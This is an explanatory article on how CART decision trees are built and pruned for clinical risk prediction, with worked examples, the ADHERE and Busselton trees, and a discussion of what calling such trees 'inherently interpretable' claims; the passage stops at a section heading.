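# Decision trees (CART) as explanations of clinical risk, and the limits of calling them inherently interpretable

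## How CART builds a risk tree from patient records

A decision tree makes a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. In medicine, the questions are about a patient (is the systolic blood pressure below 115?) and the prediction is usually a risk, such as the chance of dying in hospital or of developing heart disease within ten years. Classification and Regression Trees, or CART, is a widely used method for building such a tree from data. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone described it in a 1984 book of the same name. Researchers often call these trees "inherently interpretable", meaning that the model's own structure serves as its explanation, because anyone can, in principle, follow the questions from the top of the tree to the answer at the bottom. Whether the structure works as an explanation for a patient, or for a clinician without statistical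 training, depends partly on the questions and numbers in the tree, and therefore on how CART produces them.

A tree is one kind of clinical risk model, which takes facts about a patient and returns a probability or a risk category. Other kinds include regression equations and scores that add up points. Hospital doctors use these models to help decide who needs intensive care and who can safely go home.

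In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 patients after a heart attack and recorded 19 variables for each, hoping to predict which would die within 30 days. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* describes the tree that Breiman and his co-authors built from these records, an early use of the method in medicine. The tree has three questions, which cover the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, the patient's age, and whether the patient had sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat with an otherwise normal rhythm).

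Olshen was also one of many co-authors of *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (Goldman, Jarret and colleagues, 1982), a chest pain study published two years before the book. It applied recursive partitioning, the repeated splitting on which CART rests, to 482 emergency patients at one hospital and produced a flow chart of nine clinical factors for recognising a heart attack. On 468 patients at a second hospital, the chart did as well as the physicians. Combining it with their judgement raised specificity, here the share of patients without a heart attack who were kept out of intensive care, from 67% to 77%. Goldman and colleagues still called the protocol "not ready for routine clinical use". *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (Goldman, Cook and colleagues, 1988) describes a later version, built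 on 1,379 patients and tested on 4,770 at six hospitals. It detected 88.0% of heart attacks against the physicians' 87.8%, with a specificity of 74% against 71%, but the researchers advised against letting it override careful judgement in an individual case.

### Training data and test data

CART needs a table of past patients. Each row is one patient or one hospital stay, each column is a feature such as age or blood pressure, and a final column records whether the outcome occurred. CART grows the tree from some of these rows, called the training data. With enough questions, a tree could give almost every patient their own leaf (an end point of the tree), so it can fit the training data closely for reasons that have nothing to do with illness. Researchers therefore hold back other rows, called the test data, and count how often the finished tree is right about patients who weren't used to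 build it.

Speiser, Karvellas and colleagues (2018) did this in *Predicting in-hospital mortality in pneumonia-associated septic shock patients*, with 4,222 patients, of whom 51% died. They split the records at random into equal training and test sets. Their tree correctly predicted death or survival for 73% of the training patients and 69% of the test patients. The gap roughly measures how much of the tree's fit was specific to the training patients. A random split is a fairly mild test because both sets come from the same hospitals and years. The 1982 chest pain study used a harder test, with patients from a second hospital.

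### Choosing a split

Consider an invented training set of 200 patients, 40 of whom had the event the tree should predict. CART first lists the questions that could divide them. For a numerical feature, each question has the form "is the value at most c?" CART only needs to try values of c that occur in the data, because two cut-offs with no patient between them divide the group identically. The number of candidate splits is therefore at most the number of patients times the number of features. With 13 features, that is at most 2,600 splits, few enough for a computer to try them all.

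To rank the candidate splits, CART needs a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a group are, usually Gini impurity. If a share p of the group had the event, Gini impurity equals 2p(1−p), the chance that two patients drawn at random with replacement had different outcomes. It is zero when all patients had the same outcome and peaks at 0.5 when half of them had the event. In the group of 200, p is 0.20, so the impurity is 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32.

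Suppose one candidate question is whether the patient is over 60, and suppose it divides the group like this:

| Group | Patients | Events | Risk p | Gini impurity 2p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.320 |
| 60 or younger | 120 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
| Over 60 | 80 | 28 | 0.35 | 0.455 |

The impurity after the split is the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size: 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.455 = 0.29. The split lowers impurity from 0.32 to 0.29, a gain of 0.03.

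CART chooses the question with the largest gain. A question that divided the same patients into 100 with 16 events and 100 with 24 would gain only about 0.003, so CART would choose the age question instead. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gain is twice the product of the two groups' shares of the patients, times the squared difference between their risks. For the age question, this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.03. CART therefore favours questions that separate the risks widely without making either group very small. The formula does not include the number of patients, so two thousand patients in the same proportions would give the same 0.03, although they would be much better evidence that the difference between the age groups is real.

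CART chooses questions by impurity rather than by the number of wrong predictions, because counting errors can miss a useful split. Before the split, the best single label for the group is "no event", which is wrong for 40 patients. After it, "no event" is still the majority outcome on both sides, and it is wrong for 12 patients on one side and 28 on the other. The total is still 40 errors, even though the split has separated people at 10% risk from people at 35%. Breiman and colleagues had another reason for preferring impurity. As the American Mathematical Society explains, two splits can misclassify the same 25% of cases while only one of them produces a pure group, and that split often leads to a better tree in the long run.

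CART then repeats the whole search within the groups of 120 and 80, and again within each group that results. This is a greedy procedure, meaning that it takes the best split available at each point and never revises it. According to *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for the popular free software library scikit-learn, finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, one of a class with no known fast general method, so practical software makes locally good choices instead. This approach works worst when two features matter only in combination. If risk were high for patients with exactly one of two conditions, and low for those with both or neither, a question about either condition alone might yield no gain, and CART could miss the question that should come first. Early splits also determine which patients all the later questions compare, and Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2022)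 warn in *Tree-Values* that a slightly different set of records can lead to a very different tree.

### Stopping and pruning

Unless given a limit, CART keeps splitting each group until all its patients have the same outcome or no question can divide them. The resulting tree is nearly always too large, because its last splits fit chance patterns in the training data. Software lets users limit the tree's size, for example by setting a maximum depth or a minimum number of patients in a group. Speiser and colleagues required at least 100 patients in every leaf of their septic shock tree. The scikit-learn documentation recommends starting with a maximum depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves.

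Another idea is to stop as soon as the best available gain falls below some threshold. Breiman and colleagues rejected it, because a split with a small gain sometimes opens the way to one with a large gain. They chose to grow the tree to its full size first and cut it back afterwards. The second step, cost-complexity pruning, looks for the smaller tree T that minimises

R_α(T) = R(T) + α|T|

where R(T) is the tree's error on the training data, |T| is its number of leaves, and α, which is zero or more, is a price per leaf. At α = 0 leaves cost nothing, and pruning removes only branches that do not lower the error. As α rises, further branches stop being worth their price, until only the undivided group at the top is left. For the branch that begins at a group t, the price at which this happens is

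g(t) = (R(t) − R(T_t)) / (|T_t| − 1)

Here R(t) is the error that t would contribute as a single leaf, R(T_t) is the error with the branch in place, and |T_t| is the number of leaves on the branch. CART removes the branch with the lowest g, recalculates g, and repeats, producing a series of smaller trees, each contained in the one before.

Choosing among these trees requires an error estimate from records held out of training, because pruning never lowers training error. One option is to test each tree on a separate set of records. The other is cross-validation, which means dividing the training records into about ten parts, growing and pruning a tree on nine of them, measuring its error on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. The value of α with the lowest pooled error then determines how far to prune the tree grown on all the records. To favour smaller trees,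 Breiman and colleagues recommended the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

The result of pruning depends on how the formula measures error. Traditionally, R(T) is the share of patients whom the tree misclassifies. Suppose the 200 invented patients are the whole training set and age is the only split. The error is 0.20 both before and after the split, so g is zero and pruning removes the split at once. In scikit-learn, R(T) is instead the weighted impurity of the leaves, so g is (0.32 − 0.29)/1 = 0.03 and the split survives at any α below 0.03. Two programs that both implement CART can therefore build different trees from the same records, one assigning every patient a risk of 20%, the other assigning 10% to younger patients and 35% to older ones.

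The analyst can also keep the split by weighting some mistakes more heavily than others. For the San Diego heart attack patients, Breiman and colleagues weighted missing a patient who would die against raising a false alarm at 8 to 3. With the same weights here, a single leaf labelled "no event" has an error of 40 × 8 = 320. After the split, labelling the over-60s "event" gives 52 false alarms and an error of 52 × 3 = 156, which is lower than the 28 × 8 = 224 from labelling them "no event". The 12 events missed among younger patients add 12 × 8 = 96, for a total of 252. The split now lowers the error, and the new weights alone have changed the label on the over-60s leaf.

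### The output of a leaf

Each finished leaf holds a group of training patients. Software can summarize the group as a class, normally the more common outcome, or as the leaf risk, the share of the group who had the event. Every new patient who reaches the leaf is given the same class or risk.

Reporting only the predicted class can hide differences in risk. With equal misclassification costs, both leaves in the example carry the class "no event", even though one group had three and a half times the risk of the other. One leaf in the septic shock tree is a real example. It holds patients under 65 who received appropriate antimicrobial drugs within 6.6 hours, scored above 28 on a scale of illness severity and had blood lactate below 6.3 mmol/L. The predicted class is survival, yet about 41% of the training patients in that leaf died. Speiser and colleagues report the probabilities alongside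 the classes.

### A heart failure tree in use

The review *Prognostic Models in Heart Failure* counts the ADHERE risk tree among the earliest and most widely used models for acute heart failure. ADHERE, the Acute Decompensated Heart Failure National Registry, collected records from 263 hospitals in the United States. In *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in acutely decompensated heart failure* (2005), Fonarow, Adams and colleagues wanted a bedside tool for estimating a newly admitted patient's risk of dying in hospital. They ran recursive partitioning on 33,046 hospital stays and 39 variables, and the resulting tree uses three of those variables.

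The tree first splits patients by whether blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys work poorly, is 43 mg/dL or higher. It then splits both groups by whether systolic blood pressure is below 115 mm Hg. It splits only the patients with high urea nitrogen and low pressure again, by whether serum creatinine, another marker of kidney function, is at least 2.75 mg/dL. This produces five leaves. Mortality was 2.1% among patients with low urea nitrogen and pressure of 115 or more, and 21.9% among those with high urea nitrogen, low pressure and high creatinine, compared with 4.2% overall.

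Ebell (2007), in *Predicting Mortality Risk in Patients with Acute Exacerbations of Heart Failure*, follows one patient through the tree. A 72-year-old man has a urea nitrogen of 44, a systolic pressure of 108 and a creatinine of 1.8. These values lead to a leaf with 12.4% mortality, and no calculator is needed to reach it. But his urea nitrogen is one unit above the cut-off, and at 42 he would have ended in a different leaf.

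Mortality is well below 50% in all five leaves, so the tree would predict survival for every patient if used as a classifier. Pruning it by classification error, with both kinds of error weighted equally, would remove all its splits. The tree is clinically useful only for the risk estimates at its leaves. These estimates held up well in the next 32,229 stays in the registry, where Ebell reports mortality ranging from 2.3% in the lowest-risk group to 19.8% in the highest.

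The tree performed less well in later tests elsewhere. Aykut, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *ADHERE CART versus GWTG-HF for 30-day mortality and intensive care outcomes*, applied it to 4,812 emergency visits at one American teaching hospital between 2011 and 2019. They merged the two leaves for patients with exactly one of the first two warning signs, and counted deaths within 30 days of admission, in or out of hospital.

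| Group in Aykut and colleagues | Visits | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen below 43, pressure 115 or more | 2,691 | 107 (4.0%) |
| Either urea nitrogen 43 or more, or pressure below 115 | 1,728 | 137 (7.9%) |
| Both, with creatinine below 2.75 | 281 | 53 (18.9%) |
| Both, with creatinine 2.75 or more | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |

The first two questions still sorted patients by risk. The creatinine question did not, but the last group had only 20 deaths, so this could be chance. The probability that a patient who died was in a higher risk group than one who survived was 0.64, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50, and a seven-component points score reached 0.75 on the same visits. In a much smaller Brazilian test, *Avaliação da Acurácia do Escore ADHERE em uma Coorte Brasileira*, only the urea question separated patients with different mortality. That study could place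 just 266 patients in the tree, too few to reveal much about its lower branches.

### The Busselton tree

The ADHERE tree is a tool for clinicians, while the model in Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, is meant for members of the public who want to understand a prediction about their own heart. They used 2,279 records, each with 13 features, from the Busselton health study, a population survey in Western Australia. The outcome is whether the person developed coronary heart disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, in the following ten years. They chose a tree because trees "are inherently interpretable", and grew it using CART with Gini splits.

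Age is the main factor in the tree's predictions. People outside the 65–75 and 75–90 age bands are labelled "low risk" on age alone, in a single leaf of 1,519 records. If the tree was grown on the 1,823 records left after removing the test set, that leaf holds five in every six of them. Another low-risk leaf holds only 19 records, from people aged 65 to 75 whose ratio of total to HDL cholesterol is not normal and who drink less than 68.5 ml of alcohol a day. The tree does not use body mass index, although it was one of the 13 features.

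The tree had an accuracy of 0.92 on 456 test records, or roughly 36 mistakes. Sivaprasad and Reiter point out that accuracy counts a missed case of heart disease the same as a false alarm, although the missed case is more serious. Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. If 8% of the people in the test set had developed it, a rule that called everyone low risk would also have scored 0.92.

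Each leaf also has a p-value from a chi-square test, which Sivaprasad and Reiter offer as a measure of confidence in the prediction. A p-value is the probability, if some assumption were true, of getting data at least as far from what the assumption implies as the observed data. The chi-square test calculates a p-value for counts from a sum. Each count's contribution to the sum is the squared difference between that count and the number expected under the assumption, divided by the expected number.

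If age made no difference to risk, 20% of each age group among the 200 patients would be expected to have the event, or 24 younger patients and 16 older ones. The actual numbers were 12 and 28. The events in the two groups contribute 6 and 9 to the chi-squared statistic, and the patients without an event contribute 1.5 and 2.25, for a total of 18.75. If age made no difference, a total at least that large would occur about 15 times in a million, so the p-value is 0.000015. A value this small means that the counts fit the assumption that age makes no difference badly, but it is not the probability that the assumption is true. The calculation is meant for a question chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes, whereas CART uses the outcomes to choose its questions.

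Unlike the Gini gain, the chi-square sum grows with the number of patients, so 2,000 patients in the same proportions would give 187.5. Some tree methods choose their splits using chi-square tests. A comparison table in *Stratification of the severity of critically ill patients with classification trees* lists these tests as the splitting method of CHAID, a technique from 1980, and Gini reduction as one of the two methods CART uses. The p-values on the Busselton tree are an addition to CART and played no part in choosing the tree's questions.

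## What is claimed when a tree is called inherently interpretable

Sivaprasad and Reiter explain their choice of model for the Busselton records in one sentence: "We use DT [decision trees] since they are inherently interpretable." This could mean that anyone can see the whole model, that a person can work through it, that a particular reader will understand it, or that it explains heart disease. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

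### Four meanings of the word

A model is visible when people can inspect its complete rules, which depends on its owner as well as the method. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The model is a trade secret, but Rudin (2018) judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A patient would likewise be unable to inspect a secret decision tree that predicted their risk.

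Working through a model means calculating its prediction from a patient's values by hand, in a reasonable time. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, can be entirely public but far too large to work through. The ADHERE tree for heart failure needs at most three comparisons per patient.

Understanding depends on the reader too. Anyone can check that a serum creatinine of 1.8 is below 2.75, but someone who has never heard of creatinine cannot tell how the comparison relates to their heart. In the survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes. There is no agreed protocol for measuring either ability, and a person could answer both kinds of question correctly without knowing what the variables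 stand for.

A model explains the disease only if it captures why patients fall ill or die. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated them less aggressively, removing the cause of their low risk. Someone could follow every step of such a model and still form a false belief about asthma. Sivaprasad and Reiter likewise accept that a patient's path through their own tree gives no causal reasoning and does not show the patient how to change the prediction.

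Rudin makes the same distinction, using "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not how the world works. In this strict sense, calling a tree inherently interpretable means that a person can see it and work through it without the help of a second model. Claims that patients understand the tree or that it explains the disease need further evidence, about patients and about causes respectively.

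### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton objected that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He proposed more specific terms and asked researchers to define interpretability before making any claim about it. He divided transparency, an understanding of how a model works, into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton points out that trees complicate this definition, because a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of a path from root to leaf. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 leaves, but predicting one patient's risk takes at most ten questions. That prediction can therefore be easy to trace even if the tree is too large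 for anyone to understand as a whole.

For this reason Lipton denies that decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since on his view a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later work mostly agrees. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) rejects the claim that decision trees are always simulatable, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) adds that nobody could work out a decision in their head from a very large number of rules, even simple ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its trees simulatable by limiting their depth. Sivaprasad and Reiter's claim is about trees in general, but on this evidence it can only be true of small ones.

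Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a tree might correspond to the plain description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requirement rules out even short models if they are built on heavily engineered or anonymous features. It also applies to the numbers at the leaves. The p-values in the Busselton tree do not meet it for a reader who cannot say what a p-value of 0.03 means.

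*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not imply this, and they fit trees better, because a person can answer "is this value above 30?" without knowing what the value measures.

Lipton applies the term "algorithmic transparency" to training. With a linear model, for example, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses the term for something easier to satisfy, the ability to understand the procedure that turns an input into an output, which any single tree allows. CART does only moderately well by Lipton's standard. Anyone with the records and the settings can repeat the search and check each split, but the search is greedy, and the finished diagram doesn't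 show the splits that CART rejected.

### Who makes the claim, and why

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued that statisticians relied too heavily on models that assume a particular process generated the data, and should make more use of algorithmic methods. He also gave trees their best-known rating, writing that they "rate an A+ on interpretability" but are "good, but not great, predictors", and he gave forests an A+ for prediction. He based these grades on his own expert comparison of the methods, not on tests with readers.

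Rudin argues for using inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions because such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes, whereas a second model built to explain the first can misdescribe it. Rudin also argues that simple methods often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

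Rudin's argument that simple methods can predict about as well as complex ones may not apply to CART trees. Her examples are logistic regression and decision lists, and Breiman gave single trees the lower mark for prediction. The ADHERE tree also ranked emergency patients by risk less accurately than a points score did. Rudin counts points scores as interpretable too, so interpretability does not explain the tree's weaker result in that comparison.

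Two of Rudin's other arguments apply directly to hospital wards. Doctors often know something about a patient that is not in the database, and they can adjust a risk estimate more sensibly if they can see what has already gone into it. Long lists of inputs also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries, the number used in the ADHERE tree.

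Rudin does not offer a general definition of interpretability, because the right constraints on a model differ between fields. Nor does the argument amount to a defence of CART. Rudin lists CART among the greedy methods that tend to be inaccurate, uninterpretable or both, and says that such methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. The alternative is to search for the model that minimises

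(share of training patients misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the training accuracy that the analyst will give up to make the model one unit smaller. This resembles the pruning formula for CART, but pruning only compares cut-down versions of one greedily grown tree, while Rudin's search covers every tree of the permitted kind. The figures of 200 and 5 are an illustration and not an experimental result. Rudin also mentions reports that one company's software for optimal trees, as of 2017, often did no better than CART.

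The survey *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) reviews 89 publications and repeats an earlier verdict that interpretability has no clear definition or evaluation criteria. It uses the word for how well a person can relate a model's outputs to its input features, and reserves "explainability" for a wider idea that includes bias, fairness and the user's experience. One of its questions for any new model is whether a simpler or "glass-box" model could perform similarly. Another survey, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025), says that health professionals must understand the reasoning behind a recommendation as well as trust it. Showing them the model's structure may or may not achieve this.

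Researchers who build trees for hospitals tend to give a more practical reason. Speiser, Lee and Karvellas (2015), in *Predicting Outcome on Admission and Post-Admission for Acetaminophen-Induced Acute Liver Failure*, used records of 803 patients whose livers had failed after a paracetamol overdose. They recommend CART because its results need no calculation or application, read like a flow chart, and use distinctions that clinicians already make, such as high against low values. Logistic regression requires the user to plug numbers into an equation and exponentiate, and its results can be hard to interpret when predictors interact. Although ease of use was a reason for choosing CART, the study measured only predictive performance.

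One of their trees also shows how a short path can hide a calculation. Its three questions are about lactate, mechanical ventilation and MELD, a liver disease score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of three blood measurements. A doctor who already has the score can simulate the tree at a glance, but one who does not will need a calculator.

Another argument appeals to how doctors think. In *Discovering Effect Modification in an Observational Study of Surgical Mortality at Hospitals*, Lee, Small and colleagues (2016) studied which surgical patients gained most from hospitals with superior nursing. An earlier analysis had grouped patients by their estimated probability of death. Lee and colleagues objected that patients with very different medical problems can have similar probabilities, and that clinicians think about the specific problems. They used CART to form groups that a doctor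 would recognise, based on the type of operation and on conditions such as congestive heart failure. They give no evidence for their claim about clinicians, but a path through a tree does retain information about a patient's medical problems that a probability alone leaves out.

### Why the label matters

Calling a tree inherently interpretable can determine which models a hospital may use. Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. Under such a rule, classifying a tree as interpretable could exclude a black box that performs no better, so it would matter a great deal who makes that classification.

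The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applies a different test. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, gives the agency's current, nonbinding interpretation of the criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

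*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation on the guidance, lists what the agency recommends for this last criterion. The developer should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, and the output should include relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software", so a tree is not exempt, and complexity alone does not rule out a model. A tree diagram shows the logic and the patient's path, but not which hospitals the records came from or how the tree performed on later patients. A doctor needs that missing information to judge whether a recommendation suits the patient.

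Time also matters, because the FDA does not expect a professional to be able to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. This is partly because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software, but it would remain under full oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Software for doctors built on a tree that predicts heart disease over ten years looks much like the first case, while a tree for emergency decisions looks more like the second, however easy it is to read.

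None of this helps a developer whose users are patients, because the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, even if the user can review those recommendations independently. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists patient-facing tools among the subjects the guidance leaves out, and notes that the agency has not yet settled which decisions are time-critical. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

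### The premises of the claim

The full argument that a tree explains a patient's risk to its reader has six premises. The weaker claim that a person can work through the tree depends on only the first two.

1. The structure is the computation. The questions and the values at the leaves are the whole model, so tracing them reproduces the prediction exactly. This is true of any single tree by construction.

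2. The tree is small enough to follow. A reader can trace one patient through it and perhaps also see how it treats everyone else. In favour of short models, Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The ADHERE tree has four splits.

3. The reader has the concepts that the questions use. Age and daily alcohol intake are familiar to almost everyone. The ratio of total to HDL cholesterol is not, but a clinician knows it, and a sentence of explanation may be enough for a patient.

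4. The path states the reasons for the prediction. Its conditions are the facts that led to this leaf and not another, in terms that a doctor and a patient could discuss. Paths can include conditions that make no difference to the predicted class, and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, works with a stricter notion: a set of features that guarantees the output, with none to spare.

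5. The splits reflect something lasting. The questions should capture differences between patients that will still be there in the next group, and not accidents of the training records. The ADHERE groups have some claim to this, since they still differed widely in mortality in the registry's later hospital stays.

6. The reader can trust the number at the leaf. Someone who arrives at a leaf marked 12.4% will take that as the risk for a patient like this one, so it should be close to the rate among new patients. Any measure of confidence printed beside it should also mean what the reader takes it to mean. Trees have an advantage here, because a leaf can show how many training patients its estimate rests on and how many of them had the outcome.

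## How large a tree a person can follow

A doctor can follow the ADHERE tree because classifying a patient takes at most three questions. Many trees grown from patient records are much larger. Whether a person can follow one of these depends partly on the task, since looking up one patient takes far less reading than working out how the tree classifies all patients.

### Measures of size

The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path, so it is the most questions a person would have to follow to trace one patient. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that the number of leaves equals the number of separate rules in the tree. The number of leaves is therefore a better guide to the work of reading the whole tree. A tree in which every path has d questions has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 questions. Written as a list of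 rules, it would need d conditions for each leaf.

| Depth | Leaves in a full tree | Questions | Conditions in the written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 160 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 10,240 |

Most real trees are lopsided, so leaf count does not determine depth. A tree with 16 leaves can have any depth from 4 to 15.

A third measure is average path length, which *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) describes as the average number of questions needed to make a prediction. The ADHERE tree has a depth of three, so a prediction needs at most three questions. Only 393 of the 4,812 emergency visits that Aykut and colleagues studied needed the third question, so the average path length across all the visits was 2.08.

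The fourth measure is the number of distinct concepts in a rule. A path that splits on age three times is easier to follow than one that splits on three unfamiliar blood tests. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses "cognitive chunk" for a combination of conditions that may recur in a set of rules, whether or not it has a name. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more loosely, for each different variable. By this looser definition, the ADHERE tree has three chunks.

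Measures such as depth can miss some of the difficulty of following a tree. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of decision rules that researchers trained into language models, found that depth alone did not fully account for how complex a rule was. A tree can also be larger than the logic it expresses, because it has to repeat the same follow-up questions in every branch where they apply. Mues, Baesens and colleagues call this replication one of the main drawbacks of trees, because it can make them too large for experts to check.

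Trees have an advantage over some other collections of rules because each patient reaches exactly one leaf. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines methods that add up the contributions of several rules. Each rule is readable, but a reviewer has to find every rule that applies to the patient and combine their contributions.

There is no agreed size at which a tree becomes too large to follow. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) cites a psychological study from 2000 according to which people can understand logical rules of up to five to nine conditions, depending on their ability, when the rule is written as the shortest equivalent formula. A single path in a tree of depth four has at most four conditions, which is below that range, but even a small tree can reach it when taken as a whole. One example tree in Sivaprasad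 and colleagues has only six leaves, yet its rule for high risk has six conditions even in short form. It labels people high risk if they smoke heavily, or have high cholesterol, or have a healthy body mass index and high HDL cholesterol, or have an unhealthy body mass index and drink more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day.

### Keeping a tree small

The simplest way to keep a tree small is to limit its depth. Nemecek and colleagues chose a limit of four, partly because such a tree fits on an A4 page and partly because deeper trees would leave too few records in each leaf. A depth limit applies to every branch equally, even where one more question would help. Pruning is more selective, but it can only remove branches that CART has already grown.

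Optimal sparse trees avoid this restriction by searching among all possible trees, as Rudin recommends. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced a widely cited method of this kind, known as GOSDT. It looks for the tree d that minimises

R(d, x, y) = ℓ(d, x, y) + λH_d

where x and y are the features and outcomes of the training patients, ℓ is the loss (a measure of how badly the tree predicts those outcomes), H_d is the number of leaves, and λ is the price of a leaf. If the loss is the share of patients misclassified and λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the training patients to be worth its price.

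Building and scoring every tree would take far too long, so GOSDT rules out most of them without building them. It first turns each feature into yes-or-no questions, with a cut-off halfway between each pair of neighbouring values in the records. It then considers partial trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still be split. For each partial tree, it calculates a score that no completed version could beat. If that score is no better than the score of the best complete tree found so far, GOSDT discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It also reuses its results when different series of questions pick out the same patients. If the search finishes, GOSDT has proved that no tree built from those questions has a lower score on the training data than the one it returns.

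The choice of loss matters as much here as it does in pruning. If the loss were the share of patients misclassified, GOSDT would leave out the age split at any positive λ, because the split corrects no classification errors among the 200 invented patients. GOSDT can also use the AUC, the measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5 and the ADHERE tree scored 0.64. The age split raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.6875, so GOSDT would keep the split, with its extra leaf, at any λ below 0.1875.

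In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT one with 9 on Monk 2, a small dataset often used to test algorithms. This single example cannot establish how much smaller clinical trees would become, and the search takes a lot of computing time. In 2021, the best methods could handle thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2022 method that handled more than 245,000 records, using nearly 2,000 hours of processor time.

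In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn developed a different method, optimal classification trees. They described the tree as a set of variables, some of which can only be whole numbers. For example, one variable equals 1 if a patient falls in a particular leaf and 0 otherwise. A general-purpose solver finds the values that give the fewest errors, subject to constraints such as a minimum number of patients per leaf. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), which presents a faster version of GOSDT, compares it with a commercial version of these trees on criminal justice and credit records. The two had similar accuracy on test data. The larger optimal classification trees tended to overfit, since their training accuracy rose while their test accuracy stayed the same.

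Before the 2024 study that used CART, Sivaprasad and colleagues used GOSDT on the Busselton heart disease records. Their tree had 19 leaves and a depth of five, the minimum depth for a binary tree with that many leaves. Listing all its rules would still take at least 82 conditions. The tree classified 90.9% of the 2,134 training records correctly, but only 85% of the 534 test records, which came from the same survey. The "optimal" in GOSDT's name refers to the fit to the training data at a given penalty per leaf, not to accuracy on other people.

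The participants in Sivaprasad and colleagues' experiment never saw this tree. The researchers needed several trees of similar structure, so they divided the records by age and gender and grew trees with 6 to 10 leaves. The largest covers only men aged 65 to 70 and is based on 108 records, about 11 per leaf. Narrowing the population made the trees easier to read but left far fewer records to support each rule.

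### Experiments on size and format

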